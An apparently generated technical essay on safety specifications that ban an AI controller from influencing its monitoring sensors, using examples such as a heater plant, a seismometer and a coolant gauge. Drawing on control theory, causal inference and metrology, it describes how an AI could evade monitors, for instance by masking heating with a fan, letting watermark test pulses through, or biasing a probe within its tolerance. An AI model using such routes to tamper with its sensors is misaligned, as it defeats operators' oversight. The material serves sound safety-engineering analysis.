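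The example has two state variables. The actuator drives the first, 1 per cent of the first passes into the second at each step, and the sensor reads the second, so CB = 0 but CAB = 0.01. The sensor is protected, meaning the attacker cannot alter its output directly. Any use of the actuator then eventually appears in the reading, so no perfectly undetectable attack exists and the index is infinite. Cutting the 1 per cent coupling makes the plant output-decoupled and lowers the index to 1, the worst possible value. The model has no noise, and in a real plant a coupling this weak might be hard to detect, but the ban still imposes the condition that makes the attacker's task easiest.

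The heater plant behaves in the same way. If its probe is protected and the two devices have separate switches, the heater's index is 2, because an attacker needs the fan to hide the heat. If the devices share a switch, as in the version that passes the unit-level check, the index is 1. Adding sensors that satisfy the ban doesn't help. Milošević and colleagues prove that adding a protected sensor never lowers an index and can raise it. But a sensor that no actuator can reach adds only a row of zeros to the matrix relating attacks to readings, so by their rank test every index stays the same.

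Applying the ban to all of a plant's sensors also conflicts with observability, a standard assumption in control engineering that a plant's outputs over time, together with its known inputs, determine its state. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, assume observability to compute security indices from recorded data without knowing the plant's equations. In an observable plant, the equations CAᵏB = 0 force B to be zero, which means the actuators do nothing. If the ban holds and the actuators have any effect, part of the plant's state must be invisible to every sensor.

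Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study a weaker condition. They call an attack u undetectable if the plant could have produced the same outputs y without it, perhaps from a different initial state. This means that y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t, for some initial states x₁ and x₂. A monitor that does not know the initial state cannot distinguish the two cases. Their model also lets the attacker corrupt measurements directly.

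| Condition | Inputs it concerns | Initial states compared |
|---|---|---|
| Output decoupling | every input | identical |
| A perfectly undetectable attack exists | at least one non-zero input | identical |
| An undetectable attack exists | at least one non-zero input | may differ |

Each condition in the table implies the one below it, but not the reverse. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that undetectable attacks exist exactly when the plant has zero dynamics, in which the state moves while the output stays at zero. Many plants with zero dynamics still respond visibly to most inputs. In the original heater plant, for example, running both devices is undetectable, but running the heater alone is not. Their theorem therefore does not imply that a plant open to undetectable attacks already satisfies the ban.

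Ordinarily, an attacker has to fit the inputs to the plant's equations to stay undetected, and Milošević and colleagues note that errors in the attacker's model can spoil such an attack. Under output decoupling, every input is undetectable, even a careless one, so the sensor misses a malfunction that leaves the heater on as well as a planned attack.

### Testing a sensor by making it respond

Engineers can check a sensor by changing something it should report. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli developed this idea, known as physical watermarking, against replay attacks, in which an attacker feeds recorded readings to the operators while disturbing the plant. The abstract for Sinopoli's talk at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares the attack to intruders recording and replaying security video.

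Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that watching the readings may not be enough to detect a replay attack, because recorded data have the same statistics as live data. For a large class of control systems, the detection rate during such an attack converges to the false-alarm rate, just as it does under the ban. The remedy is to add a small random signal, the watermark, to the control input and check whether the readings respond as the plant's equations predict. Only live readings carry traces of the current watermark.

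The detector they describe takes the difference between each reading and its predicted value, squares it and scales it by its normal variance. With p sensors, the result averages p per time step in a healthy plant. During a replay attack, the average rises to

p + 2 tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, P is the normal covariance of the differences, and U describes how the watermark spreads through the plant's state. A stronger watermark makes U larger and the attack easier to detect. It also disturbs the plant more. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, accordingly treat the design as a trade of control performance for detection probability.

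In an output-decoupled plant, the watermark worsens control without improving detection. The controller acts only through B, and the prediction filter makes corrections only through C, so the watermark never leaves the part of the state that C maps to zero. Therefore CU = 0, and the extra term vanishes however strong the watermark is. In the heater plant, the equivalent test is to switch the heater on at random moments and see whether the reading rises by 5 degrees. If the ban holds, this test can't distinguish a working probe from a recording, because neither reacts to the heater.

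A response to the watermark does not prove that the sensor is sound. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, recommend active tests because passive monitoring can fail against attackers who know the plant's equations. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for a linear plant, injecting signals does not change whether undetectable attacks exist. An attacker who exactly cancels the attack's effects leaves the response to the watermark intact. For example, the AI could use the fan to mask its own extra heating while letting the test pulses through. Watermarking still catches replayed recordings and dead sensors, but the ban rules out even those checks.

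Some checks work without the forbidden causal path from the AI system to the sensor. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme in which each sensor transforms its own output and the receiver reverses the transformation. The scheme does not reduce control performance in normal operation, and it can expose a replayed signal. But it authenticates only the link from the sensor, so a probe that gives misleading readings because it sits in the fan's draught would still pass.

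Engineers could also give the monitor its own heater, since the ban covers only the AI's actions. But if both heaters warm the same vessel and the probe follows the vessel's temperature, the AI's heater changes the reading too. The probe can pass the monitor's test and satisfy the ban only if the AI has no effect on the vessel, or if something masks the effect.

### Sensors of things the AI should not affect

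The best defense of the ban is that a heated vessel is the wrong place to apply it. The AI's job there is to change the temperature, so the reading should change too. Other safety sensors measure things the AI has no legitimate reason to change, such as earthquakes, the outdoor temperature or the level of a reserve coolant tank. The AI's legitimate work does not affect these readings, so any influence on them is a reason for concern.

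The reply works for a sensor that reports outside conditions. A seismometer's reading varies with the state of the world, so it can be fully informative about earthquakes without responding to the AI. The detection result is not a problem here, because nobody relies on the seismometer to reveal what the AI did. It even helps that every policy gets the same verdict, because one proof then covers all policies and stays valid until the equipment, the AI's permissions or the surroundings change. The proof shows that the AI can neither fake nor suppress an earthquake warning, provided the model is right to omit every path from the AI to the seismometer, including vibration from the pumps the AI runs. Engineers still need a separate requirement that the seismometer be accurate, because one stuck at zero also meets the ban.

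The reserve tank is different, because one purpose of its gauge is to show whether the AI has drawn on the coolant. If the AI opens the valve, the reading on a working gauge falls, which violates the ban, while a gauge stuck at "full" would satisfy it. The engineers need one requirement that the AI not change the coolant level and another that the gauge follow the level. If both hold exactly, the AI cannot change the reading either, so banning influence on the reading adds nothing. If the AI does change the level, the gauge must show it, so the only influences on the gauge still worth forbidding are those that bypass the coolant level.

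## Why a shared physical environment defeats exact absence of influence

The exact ban protects a sensor only if the world model is right to omit every path from the AI's actions to that sensor. A shared physical environment can create such paths even for instruments that watch outside conditions, where the ban looked most reasonable. For example, a seismometer at a plant that the AI runs stands on the same ground as the AI's equipment and often shares its power supply.

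### Carriers that the equipment and the sensor share

Suppose the seismometer sits in its own cabinet on a concrete pad 200 metres from the pumps and the heater, and the modeller's causal diagram has no arrow to it from any of the AI's devices. The AI's actions could still affect the seismometer's readings through the physical environment they share.

| Carrier | Route from the AI's action to the reading | Usual countermeasure |
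|---|---|---|
| Heat | Waste heat warms the cabinet, and the electronics drift | Insulation, distance |
| Power supply | Switching a large load changes the voltage at the cabinet | Regulator, battery |
| Vibration | Pumps shake the ground under the pad | Soft mounts, filters |
| Electromagnetic fields | Changing currents induce small voltages in the signal cable | Shielding, optical fibre |
| Networks | The AI's traffic delays the packets that carry readings | Separate line |
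| Maintenance staff | Technicians recalibrate the instrument after reading the AI's reports | Independent staff |

The countermeasures weaken an influence but don't eliminate it. If the heater draws 10 amperes through a stretch of supply cable that also feeds the cabinet and has a resistance of 0.2 ohms, switching the heater on lowers the cabinet's supply by 2 volts. A regulator that reduces this disturbance ten-thousandfold still leaves 0.2 millivolts. A battery removes the need for a shared cable, but somebody has to recharge it.

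Vibration is harder to deal with, because the pumps' vibration reaches the seismometer through the ground, and the seismometer is there to measure ground motion. A mount soft enough to block the pumps' vibration would also block vibration from earthquakes. Filters help if the pumps vibrate at higher frequencies than the earthquakes of interest, but they help less if the AI can start and stop the pumps every few seconds.

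A disturbance smaller than a digital sensor's step size can still change its reading. Suppose the sensor reports in steps of 1 millivolt and the disturbance at its input is 0.2 millivolts. If noise leaves the underlying voltage equally likely to be anywhere within a step, the disturbance pushes it across a boundary one time in five. Those cases are enough to violate the unit-level ban.

This problem has already affected formal proofs about computers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

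### A path that appears at the third step

Some influences take time to arrive, and a check over too short a period misses them. Suppose the heater warms the air on the site, the air warms the seismometer's cabinet, and the cabinet's temperature shifts the reading. Let H be 1 when the heater is on, and let R, K and M be the amounts by which the air, the cabinet and the reading differ from normal. In arbitrary units,

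R(t + 1) = 0.5R(t) + H(t)

K(t + 1) = 0.5K(t) + 0.1R(t)

M(t + 1) = 0.2K(t)

Everything starts at zero, and the AI runs the heater at step 0 only.

| Step | Heater H | Air R | Cabinet K | Reading M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The modeller finds such a path by unrolling the causal graph over time, with a separate copy of each variable for each step. Arrows then run only from earlier copies to later ones. The unrolled graph contains the path H(0) → R(1) → K(2) → M(3), but no path from H(0) to M(1) or M(2). In the matrix test for output decoupling, CB and CAB are zero but CA²B is 0.02, so a check that stopped after two terms would miss the influence.

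An AI can still influence its sensors when each short period is verified separately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Shorter periods make each proof easier. But if a period lasts two steps, no action changes any reading within its own period, so every period passes. The effect appears in the next period, where verification treats the warm cabinet as a starting condition and doesn't attribute it to the AI. If the heater stays on, the reading gradually rises to 0.08 above normal even though every certificate is correct.

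Suppose the AI sees the seismometer reading M(3) before choosing H(3). This adds an arrow from M(3) to H(3), and the heater's action at step 3 affects M(6) through the air and the cabinet. The first action therefore affects M(6) through the AI's later decision as well as through leftover heat. A random error in M(3) also affects M(6), because it changes what the AI does. Engineers can break this loop by hiding the readings from the AI, but the heat still flows, and an operator who adjusts the AI's settings after looking at the readings restores the loop.

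Retraining can carry an influence even further. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It treats feedback and updating as a separate stage of the system's life, because the consequences of one decision become observations, and sometimes training data, for later ones. An unrolled graph that ends when the plant shuts down for the night omits this influence.

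### Over-approximation keeps the arrow

The exact ban conflicts with the framework that was supposed to accommodate it. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, the modeller should, where feasible, over-approximate the relevant effects, which means keeping every influence that nobody can exclude. A proof of the exact ban needs a model without those influences, so a modeller who follows the definition cannot prove the ban for the seismometer.

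Over-approximation works well for ordinary safety requirements. Suppose a model shows only that the seismometer's drift stays between −0.1 and 0.1, whichever action the AI takes. The real plant then meets the requirement "the drift stays below 1", because the model allows every run that can occur in the real plant.

The ban doesn't carry over in this way. The real drift might be −0.05 with the heater off and 0.05 with it on, both within the range. A verifier that compared the two ranges would find them identical and wrongly pass the plant. A verifier that required every pair of allowed runs to agree would reject the plant, since −0.05 and 0.05 are both allowed. The model does prove that the AI can move the reading by at most 0.2.

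A world model could be accurate enough for an AI to plan with and still fall well short of what is needed to prove that the AI has no influence on its sensors. To tamper with a sensor, the AI needs only one route that works, whereas the proof requires the modeller to know that no route exists. This limits a general argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that good enough world models must be possible. They reason that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems can exist, so can sufficiently accurate models. That is a fair argument about the accuracy that planning requires.

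### The ban at each level of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling on six levels, by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The causal arrow from the AI's action to the sensor reading is treated differently at each level.

| Level | World model | The arrow from action to reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Nobody can check for it |
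| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Depends on the training, and is hard to inspect |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models | Present in some models and absent from others |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Absent if the experts accept its omission |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract physical laws | Present unless physics excludes it |
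| 5 | No model: the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Present in some worlds |

A learned simulator can omit the arrow because nothing in its training depended on it. Wang and colleagues describe a family of models that learn only what is useful for planning towards a reward, and warn that these models may omit facts relevant to safety. A drift of 0.02 in a seismometer does not affect a reward for running the plant. If the model omits the drift, a planner can be unsafe even though it reports no violations.

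At Level 2, more data make a strong influence less probable, but they cannot distinguish an influence of exactly zero from one too weak to detect. The modeller's initial assumptions alone set the odds between those two, so any probability the verifier reports that the ban holds depends partly on those assumptions.

Expert review doesn't remove the difficulty. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, observe that anyone drawing a causal graph of a natural system must first choose its level of detail, and may leave out weak links depending on the precision required. A missing arrow then means that whoever drew the graph judged the influence too small to matter. This is good practice for most purposes, but the exact ban treats the missing arrow as a finding that the influence is zero.

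The same caution applies to models that engineers build by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues assign Level 4 or 5 to hand-made models of known or controllable environments, such as the models behind some aircraft controllers. But by their definition, such a model reaches Level 4 only once someone has verified it against physical laws, and until then engineers rely on judgement about what it can leave out.

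Their formal condition for a sound abstraction shows why a Level 4 model keeps the arrow. The true dynamics run for one step from any detailed state of the plant, and the result is then simplified. Every outcome must be among those the simplified model allows from the simplified starting state. If the real heater shifts the reading by 0.02, the simplified model has to allow for that shift.

Objects in a shared physical environment also affect each other in many faint ways. When the AI pumps a tonne of coolant from one tank to another, the coolant's gravitational pull on the seismometer changes. At 200 metres, a tonne's entire pull is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared, which is far too little for an ordinary seismometer to register, but no known material blocks it. The exact ban covers even an influence this small. Physical laws alone also don't determine how large an influence is.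 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect model of physical dynamics would still need facts about initial and boundary conditions, which in this plant include whether a cable touches the cabinet.

A specification that the AI has no causal influence on a sensor cannot hold in all possible worlds, because in some of them a wire runs from the AI's output to the sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers may want Level 5 rigour for their sensors. That rigour is conceivable for claims that follow from logic alone, such as what a program computes from a given input, but whether such a wire exists depends on the particular plant.

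### Separation that light cannot cross in time

A Level 4 model can truthfully omit the arrow from an action to a reading when the two are so far apart in space, and so close in time, that not even light could travel from one to the other. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) used this limit in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* because they needed two devices that could not influence each other by any route, including ones nobody had thought of.

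In a Bell test, two devices each receive a random bit and return either +1 or −1. If physical properties exist before anyone measures them and no influence travels faster than light, then S, a certain combination of the correlations between the outputs, cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts values up to about 2.83. A result above 2 proves little if information about one device's input could have reached the other device before it produced its output.

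The experimenters therefore placed the devices 1,280 metres apart in Delft, a distance that light covers in 4.27 microseconds. Choosing and setting up a measurement took at most 0.48 microseconds, and reading out the result took 3.7. That left a margin of 0.09 microseconds, and they estimated the uncertainty about distance and timing at no more than 0.016. Over 245 trials they found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20.

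The argument applies to every carrier of influence, including heat, vibration and electrical signals, because none can travel faster than light. But distance only delays an influence. A sensor at distance r from the AI's equipment can respond to any action older than r/c, where c is the speed of light. For the seismometer at 200 metres, that delay is 0.67 microseconds. To keep readings free of the AI's actions for one second, the sensor would have to be 300,000 kilometres away, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon.

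The timing in Hensen and colleagues' experiment isolates the devices only within a single trial. In principle, each device could still draw on everything that happened in earlier trials. The team ran a second analysis that allowed for arbitrary memory and dropped some other assumptions. This raised the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if S cannot exceed 2, from 0.019 to 0.039.

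A sensor that has to monitor the AI cannot stay behind such a barrier. When the vessel overheats, the probe detects it through a physical signal that starts with the AI's action, so any separation that delays tampering delays this signal by just as long. The seismometer does not have to monitor the AI, but it runs for years, which gives the effects of almost everything the AI does in that time long enough to reach it.

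### Measuring a small influence

Since exact zero is out of reach, the obvious replacement is a limit on size. One measure is the largest total-variation distance between the distributions of readings under any two actions:

δ = max ½ Σ |P(M = m | do(d₁)) − P(M = m | do(d₂))|,

where the sum runs over all readings m and the maximum over all pairs of actions. This is the most by which the choice of action can change the probability of any event that depends on the reading, such as the alarm sounding. The distributional version of the exact ban is the case δ = 0. Suppose the seismometer's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI can shift the reading by 0.08. Then δ is about 0.03, so the AI can change the alarm's probability by about 3 percentage points at most.

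Channel capacity measures influence in bits. It is the most information a reading can carry about the action, over all possible probability distributions of actions. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actuators to its later sensor states. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that the aim was to give artificial agents a general motive to prefer states of high empowerment, because these keep options open. A safety specification would instead cap the capacity from the AI's actions to one particular sensor.

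Such a cap on capacity depends on how the sensor's noise is modelled. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to its sensor model to keep the capacity finite. If the modeller assumes more noise than the real sensor has, the calculated capacity is too low.

A small capacity in bits can also be misleading. If an alarm sounds with probability 0.44 after one action and 0.56 after another, the capacity is only 0.01 bits, but the AI can change the alarm's probability by 12 percentage points. In general, δ can be as large as about 1.18 times the square root of the capacity in bits.

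Capacity measures what the AI could do, so *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the connection between agent and environment, which a particular controller may use only in part. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information for scientific work because it measures the influence that actually occurs, while capacity also counts inputs too rare to estimate from sparse data. A safety bound should use capacity instead. If an AI has never used the fan, the mutual information between fan and reading is zero, but the AI could still change the reading by using the fan later.

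Both δ and capacity miss an influence masked by randomness. In the earlier exclusive-or example, both are zero if the AI cannot see the coin. Janzing and colleagues handle this case by imagining that the causal arrow from the action to the sensor is cut, and that the sensor's input is replaced with random values in the action's usual proportions. Causal strength is then the relative entropy between the system's original behaviour and its behaviour after the cut. If the AI takes each action half the time, the strength is 1 bit, even if the AI sees the coin and copies it.

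This measure, too, can miss influence. It is zero for a policy that never varies its action, such as one that leaves the fan on permanently. It can also be zero for each of several arrows that together carry influence. Suppose three probes all follow the AI's action exactly, and an alarm follows the majority. Cutting any one arrow to the alarm changes nothing, because the other two probes outvote the third, but cutting all three removes the AI's influence entirely. Engineers who test the shared carriers one at a time and find each negligible may therefore miss their combined influence.

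Averages can also hide influence. If the AI fully controls a one-bit sensor in one of a thousand equally likely states, its average influence is only 0.001 bits. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the influence of an agent's action separately in each state. A safety bound should use the largest of these values.

When the AI reacts to the readings, information flows both ways, and the mutual information between the record of actions and the record of readings includes both flows. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build on a conservation law that separates them:

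I(actions; readings) = I(actions → readings) + I(readings → actions).

The first term on the right, called directed information, adds up how much the actions so far help predict each new reading beyond what earlier readings already predict. Janzing and colleagues object to it with a simple loop in which the sensor copies each action into the next reading and the AI copies each reading into the next action. Earlier readings then already predict later ones, so directed information is zero even though each side completely controls the other.

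The definition of empowerment Abel and colleagues adopt avoids this particular failure because it takes the maximum over policies, including those that stop copying and act at random. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a similar measure and gives its upper limit as T log₂ N bits for T steps and N possible actions. With four actions and 10,000 steps, the limit is 20,000 bits. Counting actions therefore rules out very little, so a useful cap has to come from the physics of the connection.

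### How a bound decays

A bound that holds for one step weakens as steps add up. The framework guarantees a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the plant stays safe for n steps, where ε is the upper limit on the model's chance of error per step. If ε is 0.001, this minimum falls to about 0.00005 over 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second. The plant may well stay safe for much longer, but the guarantee is too weak to justify approving it.

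A limit on influence per reading weakens in the same way as readings accumulate. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the AI's choices can change the distribution of the next reading by at most δ in total-variation distance. Its influence on a record of n readings, measured the same way, is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.001 and 10,000 readings, this bound is about 0.99995, so it barely restricts the AI's influence on the whole record.

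The weakening reflects a real effect of averaging as well as cautious arithmetic. The shift of 0.08 was hard to see in a single reading with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 10,000 readings with independent noise reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the same shift becomes eight standard deviations. Many alarms use long averages to suppress noise, and a faint, steady influence can affect them much more than a limit on single readings would suggest.

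The AI's planning can make ε larger than tests indicate. Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that searches thousands of options is therefore more likely than an engineer testing actions at random to choose one where the model is wrong.

### Keeping a bound useful

ε has to be about one in a million to guarantee 99 per cent over 10,000 steps, and about 3 in 10 billion to guarantee it over a year at one step per second. Testing alone cannot establish such a figure. By a standard rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below ε takes about 3/ε independent trials without an error. At one trial per second, that is 35 days for the first target and about 300 years for the second. The plant's design must therefore keep ε small, and tests can check the assumptions.

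A limit in physical units can give a stronger guarantee than a probability per step. In the heater example, the influence of each action fades as the air and the cabinet cool, so the shift in the reading never exceeds 0.08, even if the heater runs for years. Engineers can therefore lower the seismometer's alarm threshold by 0.08. Whatever the AI does with the heater, the alarm will then catch everything it would have caught without the drift, though it will also raise some extra false alarms. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows, but it does depend on the influence fading. When a technician recalibrates the instrument to remove a drift that the AI caused, the error remains after the heat has gone, and the errors from repeated recalibrations can add up without limit.

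Short deployment periods help if something returns the sensor to a known state between them, such as recalibration against a reference instrument that has not been near the AI's equipment. Otherwise, the sensor's drift carries over from one period to the next.

Engineers can also restrict what the AI sends out. If a verifier releases an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the one correct answer, the AI can choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit per question. This limits deliberate messages but not the heat from the processors, nor the timing of answers unless the verifier also fixes when they go out.

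How tightly the AI's influence on a sensor can usefully be limited depends on what the sensor is for. If an alarm is to sound in 1 per cent of safe runs and 99 per cent of harmful ones, the distributions of its readings under safe and harmful actions must differ by at least 0.98. The seismometer doesn't have to detect the AI's actions, so its limit can be close to zero. The vessel's probe does have to detect them, so a limit on the AI's total influence over it would have to be at least 0.98, which is too loose to prevent tampering. As with the coolant gauge, a tight limit makes sense only for influence that bypasses the measured quantity.

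## Banning only the paths that bypass the measured quantity

The coolant gauge suggests a more workable rule: the AI may change the sensor reading M, but only by changing the measured quantity T. Heckerman and Shachter define a property that expresses this rule exactly, limited unresponsiveness. M is unresponsive to the AI's decision in states limited by T if, for every state of the world s and all actions d₁ and d₂,

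T[s, d₁] = T[s, d₂] implies M[s, d₁] = M[s, d₂].

In words, if two actions would leave the vessel at the same temperature, they must also produce the same reading.

Heckerman and Shachter illustrate the idea with a physician who recommends for or against a treatment. Each state of the world specifies whether the patient would take the treatment and whether the patient would recover under each recommendation, which gives 16 conceivable states. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four in which the patient makes the same decision about the treatment under both recommendations but recovers under only one. In the remaining 12, the physician's advice can affect recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment.

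In the heater plant, two pairs of actions leave the vessel's temperature unchanged.

| Heater | Vessel temperature T | Reading M, fan off | Reading M, fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| on | 25 | 25 | 20 |

Both rows violate the condition, because the fan changes the reading by 5 degrees without changing the vessel. If engineers remove the fan, the AI has only two actions left, which give different temperatures. The condition then holds for this plant, which the exact ban rejected. The reading follows the vessel, and the alarm sounds at 25 degrees.

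### What the condition lets through

Limited unresponsiveness holds exactly when the reading is some function of the temperature and the state, M = g(T, s). The function doesn't have to be useful, so a dead display that always shows 20 passes. The plant in which the heater and fan share a switch also passes, because no two of its actions leave the vessel at the same temperature. The rule therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the sensor be accurate, for example that M stay within half a degree of T.

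Accuracy alone is not enough. If M is always within half a degree of T, then two actions that give the same temperature give readings at most one degree apart, so accuracy implies an approximate version of the rule. But an AI could exploit that tolerance by making the probe read half a degree low whenever the vessel approaches 24 degrees. An accuracy requirement can also be violated when the AI is not responsible. If frost shifts the probe by 3 degrees, the sensor is inaccurate, but the AI has not interfered with it.

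The condition also covers every available action, so a plant with a separately controlled fan fails even if the policy never uses the fan. To judge policies individually, engineers can choose reference actions that they know don't interfere, such as the heater off and the heater on, both with the fan off. They then compare each action the policy might take with each reference action. Running the heater and fan together brings the vessel to 25 degrees, as the heater alone does, but the sensor reads 20 instead of 25, so that action fails. Heating with the fan off passes, although it failed under an exact ban with the idle plant as the baseline. The reference actions must cover every temperature the policy can reach. If a higher heater setting brings the vessel to 30 degrees and no reference action does, the policy can use the fan to mask the extra heat without failing the test.

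A verifier can prove the condition in stages, because limited unresponsiveness is transitive. If the AI can affect the reading only through the temperature of the probe's tip, and can affect that temperature only through the vessel, then it can affect the reading only through the vessel. The probe's manufacturer could supply the first proof and the plant's engineers the second. The second proof fails when there is a fan.

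### Holding the temperature fixed

A closely related test forces the vessel to a chosen temperature and checks whether the AI's actions still change the reading. Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), calls such a change a controlled direct effect. His definition holds every other variable fixed. To test for bypass paths, engineers should fix only T, because fixing the air temperature at the probe as well would hide the fan's draught. There is no controlled direct effect on the distribution of readings if

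P(M = m | do(d₁), do(T = t)) = P(M = m | do(d₂), do(T = t))

for every reading m, every temperature t and all actions d₁ and d₂.

In the original plant, forcing T to t gives M = t − 5F, so the fan affects M at every temperature. Pearl notes that experimenters can estimate this kind of effect by randomising both the action and the intermediate variable. Here, engineers could hold the vessel at various temperatures in a water bath while switching the AI's devices on and off at random.

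The two tests disagree about the plant with the shared switch. In the controlled test, with the bath at 25 degrees, switching on the heater and fan together lowers the reading from 25 to 20, which reveals the bypass path. Limited unresponsiveness does not detect this path because the AI cannot run the fan without heating the vessel. The controlled test is the better guide here because the draught lowers the reading by 5 degrees whatever has heated the vessel, including a runaway chemical reaction.

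The controlled test can also miss actions that violate limited unresponsiveness. As in the earlier coin example, an action that flips the sign of a random error, equally likely to be +1 or −1 degree, changes every reading but not the distribution of readings. The test detects such actions if it requires the forced readings to agree in every state, not only in distribution. Passing this stricter test implies limited unresponsiveness, because forcing T to the value it would have taken anyway leaves the reading unchanged.

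Forcing a temperature has its own difficulty because, as Heckerman and Shachter point out, people need some causal knowledge to recognise a clean intervention. For example, giving someone a large sum that they know is stolen is a poor way to test whether wealth brings happiness, because knowing it is stolen may affect their happiness directly. Similarly, a water bath that chills the probe's mounting changes more than the vessel's temperature. Limited unresponsiveness avoids this problem because it compares only actions the AI can take.

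Engineers may be tempted to skip the experiment and search the plant's records for moments when the vessel was at the same temperature. That can mislead them. Let W be 1 when the mains voltage is normal and 0 when it is too low for the heater to work, each half the time, and suppose the probe reads one degree high at normal voltage:

T = 20 + 5HW

M = T + W

Among the records with T = 20, the reading is 21 half the time if the heater is off, but always 20 if the heater is on. This plant passes both tests, even though the heater appears to interfere with the probe. The difference arises because a vessel that stays at 20 degrees with the heater on must have low voltage. Heckerman and Shachter note more generally that limited unresponsiveness does not imply conditional independence.

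### Where the measured quantity ends

Both tests depend on what the specification counts as T. Heckerman and Shachter show that adding variables to the limiting set never makes limited unresponsiveness fail. If a specifier keeps adding them, every plant will therefore eventually meet the condition.

Suppose we define the measured quantity as the vessel's temperature together with the airflow at the probe. In the equations, M = T − 5F is then a function of the measured quantity, so the requirement rules nothing out. Running the fan no longer violates it, because airflow is now part of the measured quantity.

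| What counts as the measured quantity | Fan's draught | Waste heat that warms the probe | Rewired display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the vessel | violates | violates | violates |
| Vessel temperature and airflow at the probe | allowed | violates | violates |
| Temperature of the probe's tip | allowed | allowed | violates |
| The reading itself | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The narrowest definition, in the first row, matches what the operators care about. But no real plant can meet the requirement under that definition, because the shared environment always carries a little of the AI's waste heat or vibration to the probe.

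Metrologists have to draw the same boundary. The third edition of the international vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines an "influence quantity" as one that doesn't affect the quantity being measured but does affect how the instrument's indication relates to the result. One example is the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod. The temperature of the rod itself is different, because it can be part of the definition of the length being measured. Warm air in a workshop heats both, so whether its effect counts as a disturbance depends partly on the definition of the rod's length.

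The vocabulary also has a counterpart to the controlled direct effect. JCGM defines the variation due to an influence quantity as the difference in indication, for a given measured value, when the influence quantity takes two values in turn. But JCGM notes that its guide to measurement uncertainty uses an older, broader definition of influence quantity, which includes things that change the measured quantity itself. Under that definition, both the AI's heater and its fan would be influence quantities. Anyone who uses the term in a safety specification therefore has to state which definition they mean.

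"The temperature of the vessel" is imprecise because the liquid may be warmer at the top than at the bottom. JCGM calls the resulting uncertainty "definitional" and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. Suppose the AI can run a stirrer that moves warm liquid towards the probe. If T is the vessel's average temperature, stirring changes the reading without changing T, so it violates the condition. If T is the temperature of the liquid beside the probe, the condition allows stirring.

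The choice of T should depend on the danger. If the vessel fails when any part of its wall gets too hot, T should be the highest wall temperature. If T were the average wall temperature, an AI that created a hot spot near the probe could violate the condition because the probe detected the hot spot. Airflow at the probe doesn't affect whether the vessel fails, so it doesn't belong in T, although it may still belong in the specification.

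### Naming and limiting side channels

A practical specification can list the side channels it allows and limit each one. Instrument makers already do something similar with rated operating conditions. According to JCGM, these generally give a range for the quantity being measured and for each influence quantity, within which the instrument should perform as designed.

Suppose the AI's equipment may warm or cool the air around the probe, but only between 15 and 25 degrees, and each degree shifts the reading by 0.02. Changing the air temperature can then shift the reading by at most 0.2 degrees at any vessel temperature. If the engineers allow another 0.1 degrees for unlisted routes, two actions that leave the vessel at the same temperature may produce readings at most 0.3 degrees apart. The fan's 5-degree effect is far outside this limit. If the probe is otherwise accurate, lowering the alarm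 threshold from 24 to 23.7 degrees ensures that effects within the limit cannot hide a vessel at 24 degrees.

The allowance for unlisted routes needs its own justification, such as insulation tests or one of the bounded-influence measures discussed earlier. The limits on listed routes matter just as much. If airflow is listed as a permitted side channel without a limit, the AI can use the fan freely, just as if airflow were included in T.

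Whether an action bypasses the measured quantity can depend on the action's size. In Heckerman and Shachter's physician example, a small payment to take the drug may affect recovery only through the drug, but a patient could spend a large payment on better health care. Similarly, a heater that affects only the vessel at low power may warm the probe's cable at high power, so engineers need to test it at the highest setting the AI can use.

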